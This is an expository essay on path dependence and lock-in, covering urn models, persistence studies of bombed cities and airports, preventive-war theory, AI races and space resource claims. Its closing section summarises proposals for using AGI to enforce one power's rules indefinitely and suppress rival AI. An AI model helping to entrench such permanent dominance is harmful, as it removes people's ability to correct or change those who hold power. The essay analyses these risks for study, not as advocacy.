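In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur found three similar patterns in a market where two new technologies compete. The model became famous through his later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Buyers arrive in random order, and each chooses technology A or B once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A technology's value also depends on how many people have already bought it. Further purchases may raise that value, because makers learn from experience, or lower it, because popularity makes scarce inputs more expensive.

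Suppose buyers choose between technologies A and B. Each buyer gets 10 points from their favourite or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 points for each earlier buyer of the one they choose. Someone who prefers B will switch to A once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, because its popularity then outweighs the 2-point difference in taste. From then on, everyone chooses A. Until one technology has that lead, each new buyer is equally likely to choose A or B. On average, one technology locks in after 441 buyers. If A gets 10 buyers ahead, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 74 percent.

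If popularity makes a technology worse, buyers switch to whichever technology is behind, and the lead stays within fixed limits. If popularity has no effect, the lead keeps changing at random. After 10,000 buyers it is typically about 100, a market split of only 50.5 to 49.5. Whether chance fades can therefore depend on what one measures, because the difference in buyers grows while the difference in market shares disappears.

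An observer who knew everyone's tastes could calculate the odds of lock-in to A or B but could not predict the winner. If A's supporters preferred it by 4 points instead of 2, A would win about two-thirds of the time. The winner may also be the worse choice in the long run, because buyers consider only what each technology is worth to them now and may never try one that would have improved more with use. Once the market has locked in, a small subsidy is too late to change the outcome. After another 100 sales of A, even people who naturally prefer B would need a subsidy of more than 10 points to choose it, which is more than B was worth to them at the start. In a commentary also titled *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the social scientist Scott Page writes that economists had generally assumed that markets choose the best technology, and that the 1989 article showed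 this is true only under certain conditions.

The lock-in is permanent partly because the model leaves out events that could end it, such as buyers replacing old machines or a third technology arriving. After lock-in, chance has no effect because all buyers make the same choice, whatever order they arrive in. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if their improvements run out before either locks in. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report simulations in which even enormous changes to the strength of the popularity effect usually failed to undo a lock-in. They argue that a further force besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions, can break it.

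### The Pólya urn

Chance can also settle an outcome gradually, without any threshold. The standard example is the Pólya urn, which George Pólya used to model the spread of disease, among other things. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Each step, repeated forever, consists of drawing a ball at random and putting it back with another of the same colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that the share of red balls always approaches a fixed value, and that every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

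This happens because the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After ten draws, each number of reds from zero to ten has a chance of 1 in 11.

Early draws decide most of the result. The first n draws settle, on average, n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share. That is half after two draws, 80 percent after eight and 98 percent after 98. The first colour drawn ends up in the majority three times out of four. If eight of the first ten draws are red, black has only a 3 percent chance of ending up ahead. The urns all start out identical and differ only in which colours are drawn. Page distinguishes this kind of path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences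 at the start lead to different outcomes.

Later draws matter less because one more ball hardly changes the mix in a fuller urn. This model fits things that accumulate, such as users, installed machines or trained engineers, reasonably well. It fits military power less well, because a war does not become less destructive when many wars have come before it, so a late shock can still overturn an old lead.

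With a small change to the rules, early draws no longer affect the urn's long-run mix. In Bernard Friedman's version, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour, much as diffusion gives the follower part of what the leader gains. Pemantle points out that the share of red eventually approaches one half even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other.

But early luck can take a very long time to fade. If each draw adds *a* balls of the drawn colour and *b* of the other, and *a* is more than three times *b*, halving the distance from an even split takes about 2^((*a* + *b*)/(2*b*)) times as many draws as before. With 9 and 1, that is 32 times as many. With 1,000 and 1, it is about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many, far more than any real process could reach. A proof that early luck fades in the limit may therefore be useless for predicting the next thousand or million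 years.

### Two stable outcomes and a threshold

In another version of the urn, someone draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of the majority colour. If the share of red is x, the chance of adding a red ball is

3x² − 2x³

This probability is 65 percent when 60 percent of the balls are red and 35 percent when 40 percent are. The share of red therefore tends to rise when it is above one half and fall when it is below. Pemantle shows that one colour always takes over completely. An even split is possible in principle, but random variation in the draws pushes the urn away from it. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studies a wide class of such processes and finds that they typically have several possible outcomes, with early random fluctuations selecting among them.

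The convergence clubs described earlier also have a threshold. A country that falls below it drifts away from the frontier instead of catching up. But if shocks stay as large as ever, they can also push a country or a rival back across the threshold. How long that takes depends heavily on their size. Suppose that without shocks the gap would follow

dg/dt = 0.1g(1 − (g/ln 4)²)

A small gap then grows by about 10 percent a year, and a gap above 4-to-1 shrinks. The rivalry has two resting points, a 4-to-1 lead for either side, and parity is the threshold between them. With yearly shocks of σ = 0.2, chance takes about 600 years on average to turn one side's 4-to-1 lead into a 4-to-1 lead for the other. With σ = 0.1, it takes nearly 700,000 years.

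Halving the shocks thus makes the lead last more than a thousand times longer. Someone who estimated σ from a calm century could conclude that the lead would last practically forever, when an estimate that realistically allowed for rare, large wars would have given a few centuries.

### Temporary leads that end a rivalry

Paths can also split for good when no gap ever lasts. In the example near the start, a 4-to-1 lead that decayed at λ = 0.14 put the follower at risk for about five years (more exactly, 4.95), until it fell to 2-to-1. Suppose that during those years the yearly chance of an event that ends the rivalry, such as a conquest, is 5 percent. (A later section takes up which events could do this.) The chance that the rivalry ends during this one lead is

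1 − 0.95^4.95 ≈ 22%

If technology spreads twice as fast, with λ = 0.28, the danger to the follower lasts about two and a half years and the chance falls to 12 percent.

Leads can also recur. Each gap closes, as the convergence view predicts, unless the rivalry ends first. If a new 4-to-1 lead opens every time the old one has faded, there is a 92 percent chance that one of the first ten ends the rivalry. With diffusion twice as fast, the chance is still 72 percent.

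These numbers are only illustrative. The order of the leads also matters. If the two rivals take turns in the lead and whoever is ahead when the event comes wins, the side that leads first wins 56 percent of the time. If the other side had led first, the odds would be reversed. An early accident therefore affects who eventually wins, even if its direct effect on the gap disappeared centuries earlier.

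Ordinary shocks can create this danger without a dramatic breakthrough. In the earlier example with σ = 0.2 and λ = 0.14, they put one side more than 2-to-1 ahead about 7 percent of the time. If the rivalry has a 5 percent chance of ending in each year of such a lead, the chance that it ends within a century is a little over a quarter. Doubling λ reduces that chance to less than 5 percent, a much larger reduction than for a single lead, because faster diffusion shortens large leads and also stops most small ones from growing large.

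If leads never stop coming and each carries the same risk of ending the rivalry, the rivalry will eventually end. It has a chance of lasting only if the leads stop or the risk falls fast enough from one lead to the next. The table shows that a slow decline in risk is not enough.

| Danger in each successive lead | Chance that the rivalry has ended after 10 leads | After 100 leads | In the long run |
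|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| 22% divided by the number of the lead (22%, 11%, 7%, ...) | 50% | 70% | Certain |
| Half the danger of the lead before (22%, 11%, 6%, ...) | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The rivalry has a chance of lasting forever only if the dangers of all the leads add up to a finite total. In the middle row, the dangers fall towards zero too slowly for that, so the rivalry is certain to end eventually. But it would still have an 18 percent chance of surviving a thousand leads, so knowing that it must end may not help predict what happens over any period that people care about.

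It is hard to know whether the danger falls. Rivals may learn from a narrow escape and build deterrents, or they may build weapons that make the next lead more dangerous. The calculation also treats the leads as independent, but a follower that barely survives one lead may be weaker during the next.

### Random events that erase differences

In Tarsney's model, by contrast, chance events erase the effects of earlier actions. An effect survives for t years with probability e^(−rt), where r is the yearly rate of erasing events. If r is 1 percent, an effect has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years.

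The model uses this to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which counts as one unit of value. Work on preventing human extinction would make civilisation more likely to exist a thousand years from now, the point from which the model measures time. Tarsney deliberately assumes a tiny increase of p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two chances in a hundred trillion.

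If humanity stays on Earth and creates the same value v every year, the expected value of this work is the sum of pve^(−rt) over all future years, or about

pv/r

With v at 600,000 units a year, pv is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Preventing extinction is therefore the better use of the money only if r is below that, which means fewer than about one erasing event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers this requirement extremely demanding.

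The result is much more favourable if civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, because the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The threshold is then about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. The value also becomes far more sensitive to r, rising from 3.3 units to about 33,000 when r falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵.

Both thresholds are strict because p is low. If spending $1 million reduced risk by one in ten billion and the future Solar System supported 100 times as much value as today, the threshold without space settlement would rise to 0.006 a year, or one event about every 170 years.

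Uncertainty about r also raises the chance that an effect lasts. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a year. The average of the two rates implies a 0.6 percent chance that an effect survives a thousand years, but the true chance is 45 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that r is low. Over longer horizons, the chance of survival depends more on the lowest plausible rate.

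Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds despite the worry that effects fade, provided one is willing to maximise expected value. But the case may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, perhaps 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and many people doubt that we should base decisions on such small probabilities. Tarsney also suggests that r, the rate at which later events cancel the difference an action makes, is probably higher for reforms of institutions or values than for preventing extinction, because later events can more easily undo a reform or bring it about anyway.

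Tarsney acknowledges that a constant r is a simplification. As in the series of leads, if the rate of erasing events falls fast enough for their expected total to be finite, a difference has some chance of lasting forever. Growing safety has opposite effects in the two models, because it preserves the effect of an action that might otherwise be erased but prolongs a rivalry that might otherwise end.

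### What decides between erasing and fixing

The same kind of event, such as a devastating war, can erase one difference between two possible histories and make another permanent. In Tarsney's model, the state of the world after the first event doesn't depend on its state before. If a catastrophe destroys civilisation in the year 5000, the world is empty afterwards whether or not someone prevented an earlier extinction. In the model of temporary leads, the outcome depends on who is ahead at the time. If A leads in one history and B in the other, the same war leaves A in charge in the first and B in charge in the second.

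A random event therefore erases the difference between two histories when it brings both to the same state, and makes the difference permanent when it takes them to different states and nothing later brings them back together. Closing gaps between rivals help erase differences, because they leave less time for an event to happen while one side is ahead.

When both kinds of event are possible, they race each other. If erasing events arrive at rate r and fixing events at rate h, the chance that a fixing event comes first is

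h/(h + r)

If events that make a lead permanent occur at a rate of 5 percent a year, and events that erase it at 20 percent a year, the lead has a 20 percent chance of becoming permanent. The chance is 22 percent for a lead that fades smoothly over five years, so it makes little difference whether a lead wears away or ends suddenly.

A difference that an event appears to fix may still be temporary. Suppose one side wins and dominates, but every year there is a 0.1 percent chance that the dominant side, whichever it is, loses its place to the other. After a thousand years, the original winner has a 57 percent chance of being dominant, and after five thousand years its chance is almost exactly 50 percent. The event's effect is still erased in the way Tarsney describes, but over a longer time. The event makes a permanent difference only if the chance of reversal is zero or falls quickly enough,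 which depends on whether the winner can protect its position better as time passes.

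## What past shocks did to long-run paths

To find out whether a shock had lasting effects, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it. The most convincing studies compare places or states hit by a shock with similar ones that were not. Most of these studies cover cities, districts or single industries rather than great powers, but the question is still whether a path returns to its old course.

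### Bombed cities and districts that recovered

Allied bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War and killed about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80 percent of these cities had almost no damage, sometimes by luck. Clouds hid Kokura, the intended target of the second atomic bomb, so the bomber crew dropped it on Nagasaki instead.

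Davis and Weinstein estimated that by 1960 a typical bombed city had regained all of its wartime population loss relative to other cities. To keep ordinary growth from distorting the result, they used only the part of the 1940–1947 population change that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain. Allowing for prewar growth lowers the 1960 estimate to 76 percent, but the estimate reaches 100 percent by 1965. In the gap equation, regaining 76 percent in 13 years means a λ of about 0.11, a little slower than the recovery of defeated great powers.

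Government money explains little of this recovery. It added less than one percentage point to growth between 1947 and 1960 in the four worst-hit cities, which grew by 55 to 96 percent. Returning refugees probably explain more. In cities with casualties, only about 1 percent of residents died on average, so most of the people who had left could come home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test, because the atomic bombs killed about 21 percent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took a little longer than most. Davis and Weinstein's follow-up, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, covered 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries and again found no sign that the bombing had moved cities onto a different path.

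Japan was already an industrial country. A poorer country might fall into a poverty trap, in which people left with too little cannot save enough to rebuild. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, looked for such traps in 584 Vietnamese districts. The bombs dropped in the Vietnam War weighed at least three times as much as those dropped in the whole Second World War, and about 70 percent of the bombing fell on a tenth of the districts.

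The American military did not choose its targets at random, so comparing bombed and spared districts could mislead. Miguel and Roland therefore estimated the bombing's effect using each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, where the bombing was heaviest. Foreign powers had settled on that line in 1954, and it could as easily have been the 16th or the 18th. The method works if distance from the line affected later poverty only through the bombing.

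Miguel and Roland estimated that an average amount of bombing raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, when the national rate was about 41 percent. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Heavily bombed provinces may have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew about one percentage point a year faster than elsewhere. In 2023 they published a *Corrigendum* because they had placed districts about two degrees too far north. The correction changed the estimates only modestly.

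Vietnam's recovery was partly due to the state, which invested extra money in heavily bombed regions. The most extreme bombing may have had lasting effects. Poverty remained high in Quang Tri, the worst-hit province, and the analysis excluded its most heavily bombed district as an outlier.

There may be other exceptions. In *Apocalypse Laos*, Riaño and Valencia (2021) call the legacy of the American bombing of Laos devastating. Unexploded bombs still make some of the country's land dangerous to farm, so the shock did not end with the war. Two studies also found some evidence that the Second World War permanently changed how people were distributed among West German cities.

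### An air hub that moved and towns that stayed

Berlin had the largest airport in Europe in 1937 and handled 31 percent of German air passengers, while Frankfurt handled under 10 percent. By 1988 Frankfurt had 37 percent of West German passengers and Berlin 8 percent. In *History and Industry Location*, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007) used the division of Germany and its reunification in 1990 to test whether an industry can settle permanently in a new place.

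They compared trends in passenger shares at Germany's ten main airports before and after the country's division and reunification. Division clearly changed the trends for Berlin and Frankfurt. Reunification had no detectable effect, and by 2002, when the data end, the hub had shown no sign of returning to Berlin. In the 15 other European countries they examined, the largest airport in 1937 was still the largest in 2002.

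Frankfurt does not appear to have kept the hub because it had become the better location. Of its 24 million departing passengers in 2002, only 4.6 million started their journey within 50 kilometres of the airport, compared with 5.1 million in Berlin. Frankfurt was far ahead in total mainly because people changed planes there or travelled a long way to reach it. Redding and colleagues calculated that 2.5 million extra passengers a year would be worth about €0.9 billion in total, even at a profit per passenger that they considered too high. Berlin's planned new terminal would cost about €2 billion and have at most a third of the capacity needed to replace Frankfurt. Moving the hub back would therefore cost more than it earned, even if Berlin would have been just as good a place to build it originally.

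Frankfurt's lead probably began when the American armed forces chose its airport as their European terminal in 1948. The airport also gained a second runway during the Berlin airlift. Hamburg, Munich and Cologne had been about as busy before the war, so a different decision could have put the hub in one of them.

The study shows that such a shift can happen, but not how often. Redding and colleagues chose airports because hubs are expensive to build and become more useful with every added route, which makes them unusually likely to stay where they are. Division also lasted more than 40 years and most people expected it to be permanent, so airlines had far more reason to move than the residents of Japanese cities did after a few months of bombing.

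American river towns provide evidence over a longer period. Traders once had to carry boats or cargo overland around rapids, a practice called portage, and towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up where they stopped. Canals and railways made portage obsolete in the nineteenth century. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) asked whether the towns that had depended on it then declined.

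Bleakley and Lin compared land near old portage sites with other land in the same river basins, allowing for the general benefits of being near a river. They describe the sites as 50 to 110 percent denser, depending on the measure, but these figures are differences in logarithms. As ratios, small census areas near a portage site have about three times the population density of comparable areas, and counties about two and a half times. Sites that once served a larger area upstream are denser today, as one would expect if trade created the towns. As a check, Bleakley and Lin also looked at places further inland on the same rivers and found no significant effect.

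The portage towns did not shrink relative to places that had once been equally dense. Old buildings probably don't explain this, because only a small fraction of today's housing dates from the portage era. Bleakley and Lin think the towns more likely lasted because people and firms want to be near each other, and an existing town gives them an obvious place to gather. They could not rule out that some old investment they did not measure keeps the towns large.

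### When an assassin succeeds or fails

In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Such luck often decides whether an assassination attempt succeeds, which creates a natural experiment. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) compares what happened after successful and failed attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004.

Countries whose autocrat was killed in an assassination attempt were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than countries whose autocrat survived one, and on average the change lasted. This is unusually direct evidence that chance can alter a country's institutions, because the two groups differed mainly in whether the attempt succeeded. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

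An increase of 13 points also means most assassinations did not produce such a change. Part of the difference may come from the failed attempts, since a ruler who survives may crack down on opponents. Even a sustained change may not have a permanent effect, since the country might have become democratic later anyway.

### Did the QWERTY keyboard win by accident?

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the most famous example of lock-in. Typists learned the layout that most offices used, and offices bought the machines that typists knew, so QWERTY's early lead reinforced itself, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. David argued that the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s was faster, and that the market had therefore settled on an inferior standard.

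Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was almost no evidence of Dvorak's superiority. A US Navy study often cited in Dvorak's favour compared dissimilar groups of typists and measured each group's progress differently. Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government, described in the article *Dvorak keyboard layout*. He retrained QWERTY typists on Dvorak, and they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave them further training alongside equally able typists who had stayed with QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak.

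A standard can stay locked in only while switching would take more effort than it saves. If Dvorak made people type 20 percent faster, typists would recover 100 hours of retraining after roughly 500 hours of typing, and many employers would have switched. If it made them only 2 percent faster, recovering that time would take 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time typing. QWERTY's survival is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for Dvorak, but not against a small one.

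A standard can depend on its history without being inferior. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested stories about QWERTY's origins using probability theory and simple computer searches, and concluded that particular historical circumstances strongly influenced the layout's development. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argued that the layout came from careful design and a strategy for protecting intellectual property.

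If they are right, QWERTY is a poor example of a technology that beat a better rival by accident. It looks more like a portage town, with an early advantage on mechanical typewriters that no longer matters on a phone. Lock-in better explains why people still use the layout than why it won.

### Are findings of persistence statistical errors?

Many other studies claim that events centuries ago still affect the places where they happened. The economist Morgan Kelly argues that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because neighbouring places resemble each other in ways such as climate, religion and wealth. Data on 500 districts therefore contain far less information than 500 independent observations would.

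Suppose the 500 districts form 25 groups of 20, and the districts within each group are almost identical. There are then effectively only 25 observations, and the true standard error is √20, or about 4.5, times as large as one calculated as if all 500 districts were independent. The t statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant if its t statistic is at least about 2. A t statistic calculated as 9 would really be about 2, which is borderline.

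Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, generated pairs of unrelated variables in which nearby places had similar values. Standard tests often found strong relationships between them, and could understate the role of chance by several orders of magnitude. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* then applied three basic checks to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

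Researchers still disagree on the best correction. Kelly's *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* notes that existing methods give markedly different answers, and proposes testing whether a historical variable predicts the present better than artificial noise with the same geographical pattern. Conley and Kelly's newer paper (2024), also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, offers a different regression method.

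The criticism affects the studies described here to different degrees. Bleakley and Lin anticipated it by treating each river basin as a single group when they calculated their standard errors. They also tried several other corrections and reached broadly similar conclusions. Their main estimate has a t statistic of 3.3, which is not suspiciously large. The studies of the air hub and the assassinations do not depend on comparing hundreds of neighbouring places.

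Understated standard errors can make chance patterns look like lasting effects, but Miguel and Roland found no lasting effect in Vietnam. The risk in their study is that larger standard errors would widen the range of plausible effects and make lasting damage harder to rule out. They did allow for similarities within provinces, and another correction for distance hardly changed the results.

Kelly's work makes lasting effects look rarer than the published literature suggests, which favours the convergence view. But a result that is no longer significant does not prove that an effect faded, because it may be impossible to tell from the data whether it did.

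### Why some shocks last

Much of the difference between these cases comes from whether the advantage that originally supported an outcome survived the shock, and whether more than one outcome could sustain itself, as in the earlier models with several stable outcomes.

| Case | Did the original advantage survive? | Could another outcome sustain itself? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed Japanese cities | Mostly | Unclear | Recovered within 20 years |
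| Bombed Vietnamese districts | Mostly | No clear sign of it | Little or no difference after about 25 years |
| Germany's air hub | Not during division, but largely afterwards | Yes | Moved to Frankfurt and stayed |
| American portage towns | No | Probably | Remained large |

Davis and Weinstein think Japan's bombed cities recovered because the bombing left their natural advantages, such as harbours and mountains, intact. The ranking of Japanese regions by population density was similar in 1600 and 1998, with a correlation of 0.83. Bleakley and Lin suggest that geography matters less in the American South and Midwest, where many sites were about equally suitable for a town.

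The Japanese recovery does not rule out lock-in, however. Redding and colleagues note that surviving roads, buildings and property rights may have guided people back to the old sites. The bombing may also have been too small a shock to push cities into another stable outcome. When a city loses half its people and then recovers, people may be returning because it is the best location or merely because they expect others to return.

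Portage towns are a better test because they remained after their original advantage disappeared. Germany's air hub is an even better one, because it moved to Frankfurt while the country was divided and stayed there after most of the reason for moving had gone. Recovery from a brief shock is therefore weak evidence that the effects of a longer or larger one would also fade.

### From one country to the whole world

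These studies provide little evidence about a shock that leaves one global power without a rival. Bombed cities could draw on people, food and capital from places the bombing had spared, and their governments wanted them to recover. Nobody tried to keep Hiroshima small in the decades that followed, but a dominant power might have the motive and the means to keep a defeated rival weak.

Comparisons within a country also miss effects shared by the whole country. Miguel and Roland acknowledge that they could not estimate the war's effect on Vietnam as a whole. Vietnam's income per person in 2005 was about $3,300, compared with $8,700 in Thailand and $16,500 in Malaysia. The war may explain part of that gap, but so may differences in policies and institutions. A shock to the entire world would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

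The number of independent cases is also smaller than it seems, for much the same reason that Kelly gives. All 66 bombed Japanese cities were in one country, which lost one war and had one occupier. The United States let Japan rebuild and trade. If it had kept Japan poor, every city would have suffered, but their relative sizes might still have recovered, and a comparison between cities would have shown little lasting damage.

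## How a temporary lead could become permanent

A leader whose advantage will fade in twenty years could use that time to make its dominance permanent. It might attack the rival, claim resources the rival will need later, or build institutions that keep it in charge even after the rival has caught up. All of these are harder than winning a temporary lead, and past leaders could rarely manage any of them.

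### Attacking before the rival catches up

War destroys wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why rational states still fight. One is that they hide or exaggerate their strength. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some settlement to war but no higher authority can make them keep to it.

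A follower that is catching up has this problem. It can promise not to use its future strength against the leader, but once it is strong it will have good reason to break the promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when this leads to war. Suppose the winner takes everything in dispute, war destroys a share d of it, and the follower's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. A leader that cares enough about the future does better to attack now if

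Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the leader gains by fighting now rather than later, and the right side is what the war destroys.

If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined power, a leader with a 4-to-1 advantage has an 80 percent chance now and a 50 percent chance once the follower catches up. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, the leader can expect 64 percent of it (0.8 × 0.8) from attacking now. If the leader waits until parity, the follower can expect 40 percent (0.5 × 0.8) from a war and will demand at least that much to keep the peace. That leaves the leader at most 60 percent, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

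| Share of the prize that war destroys | Leader's expected share if it attacks now | Leader's share if it waits and settles at parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 55% |
| 20% | 64% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 65% |
| 50% | 40% | 75% |

Attacking stops being worthwhile when war destroys more than about 23 percent.

How fast a follower catches up also affects the risk of war. A weak follower can try to keep the peace by making concessions, but in any year it can concede at most everything in dispute that year. If it catches up slowly, it can spread its concessions over many years. Powell therefore finds that war is most likely when a large shift in power happens quickly. When technology spreads rapidly, the follower is in danger for less time, but the leader has more reason to attack immediately.

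The theory doesn't fit every case. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that it predicts that rising states will behave peacefully, because they will be stronger later. Yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

Winning a war doesn't make a lead permanent either. Defeated great powers have typically recovered within 15 to 20 years, so the leader would have to occupy the loser, break it up or stop it from rebuilding for as long as the lead was meant to last.

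### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb, and some people wanted to act before it did. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. The American government proposed such control in 1946 but did not attack when the Soviet Union refused.

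The American atomic monopoly may have been worth less than it seems. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not force it to surrender. In Powell's model, a leading state with such a poor chance of winning and such heavy expected losses would wait rather than attack.

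American leaders may also have thought they had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Others attribute American restraint to moral and political objections to preventive war, which President Truman in 1950 called a weapon of dictators.

Events in 1950 help to separate these explanations. By then the American arsenal had grown several times over and still dwarfed the Soviet one, but it was now clear that the Soviet Union was catching up. The United States again did not attack. Bad forecasts cannot explain that decision, and a shortage of bombs explains it less well than before. Moral objections remain a possible reason, but so does the threat that Soviet troops still posed to Western Europe.

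The monopoly shows that a leader with a powerful new weapon does not always use it to stop a rival. It is weaker evidence about what a leader would do if it could disarm a rival with little loss to itself. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 to keep those countries from building nuclear weapons, and it lost little in either raid.

### Attacks on a leader about to pull away

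In Powell's model, the side with a reason to attack is the one that expects to lose ground, which is the follower if the gap is about to widen. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's commitment problem to this situation and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks).

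*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument against those who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to succeed could defeat any other, including nuclear powers. If rivals believe this too, they have reason to sabotage or bomb the US project's data centres and chip factories before it succeeds. They might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

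Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for the leader to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The leader might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the leader might lose. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would be safer if they agreed not to build superintelligence and each could check that the other was complying.

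An advantage from striking first makes such restraint harder. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated encounters do not help them cooperate, because a dead man cannot retaliate. In Powell's version, striking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f. No settlement is then safe from attack if

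2f(1 − d) > d

With f = 0.1, this is true if war destroys less than about 17 percent of the prize.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on superintelligence bringing a sudden leap in military power. They think other states could develop their own AI and keep up if progress were gradual. But a gap can widen gradually through economic feedback, and a follower might fall far behind without any single event that seemed worth going to war over.

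### Claiming resources that nobody owns

A leader might also secure its position without attacking anyone. In Davidson's essay for Forethought, a country uses a temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined.

How much the leader gains depends on how countries divide these resources. Suppose the leader produces 60 percent of world output. If each country claims a share of space equal to its share of output, the leader gets 60 percent and stays 1.5 times as strong as everyone else combined. If the first to arrive can shut others out, the leader might take 90 percent and become nine times as strong. Davidson thinks such a winner-takes-all contest is plausible but does not try to settle whether it would happen. Rivals who expected this would have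 good reason to resist.

If the contest for resources is not winner-takes-all, claiming them could make a country's existing dominance permanent but would not create it. Suppose a head start in AI temporarily raises a country's share of world output to 90 percent. Once the country reaches the limits of technology, its rivals can catch up and its share will fall. But if countries divided the solar system's resources in proportion to output during its lead, the country keeps 90 percent of them.

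MacAskill's essay for Forethought extends the argument to other stars. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, so claiming them could begin soon after AI made the technology possible. Auctioning the star systems might not prevent a lasting imbalance, because whoever was richest at the time could buy the most.

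Goldstein and Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* that early owners often lose their dominance. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous advantages, but neither dominates its world market today. Trade moves resources to people who can use them better, inventors find substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies.

A government can break up a dominant company, as the American government did with Standard Oil, but a state that owned most of the solar system would have no government above it. Trade might let others use the solar system's energy, but they would have to pay the state for it, and energy has no obvious substitute.

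### Using AI to enforce fixed rules

A leader could also try to make its laws or values permanent. Many writers call this lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

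A locked-in feature can still change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might take many forms over the centuries, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won. MacAskill prefers to define lock-in this way rather than as a state nobody can escape, because rulers may be able to give up power but never do so.

Past regimes often ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, or the people rebelled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these weaknesses. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, a dominant power would write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. It would make all military and police AI obey the constitution, and it would prevent anyone from building AI that did not. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places, so no single disaster could destroy them all. If later versions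 drifted from their original goals, the original could check and correct them, as if a court could consult the people who wrote its constitution centuries earlier.

Other technologies could help make a lead permanent. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. They might also choose the values of future people and AI systems so that nobody would want to rebel, and a dictator might then need no secret police.

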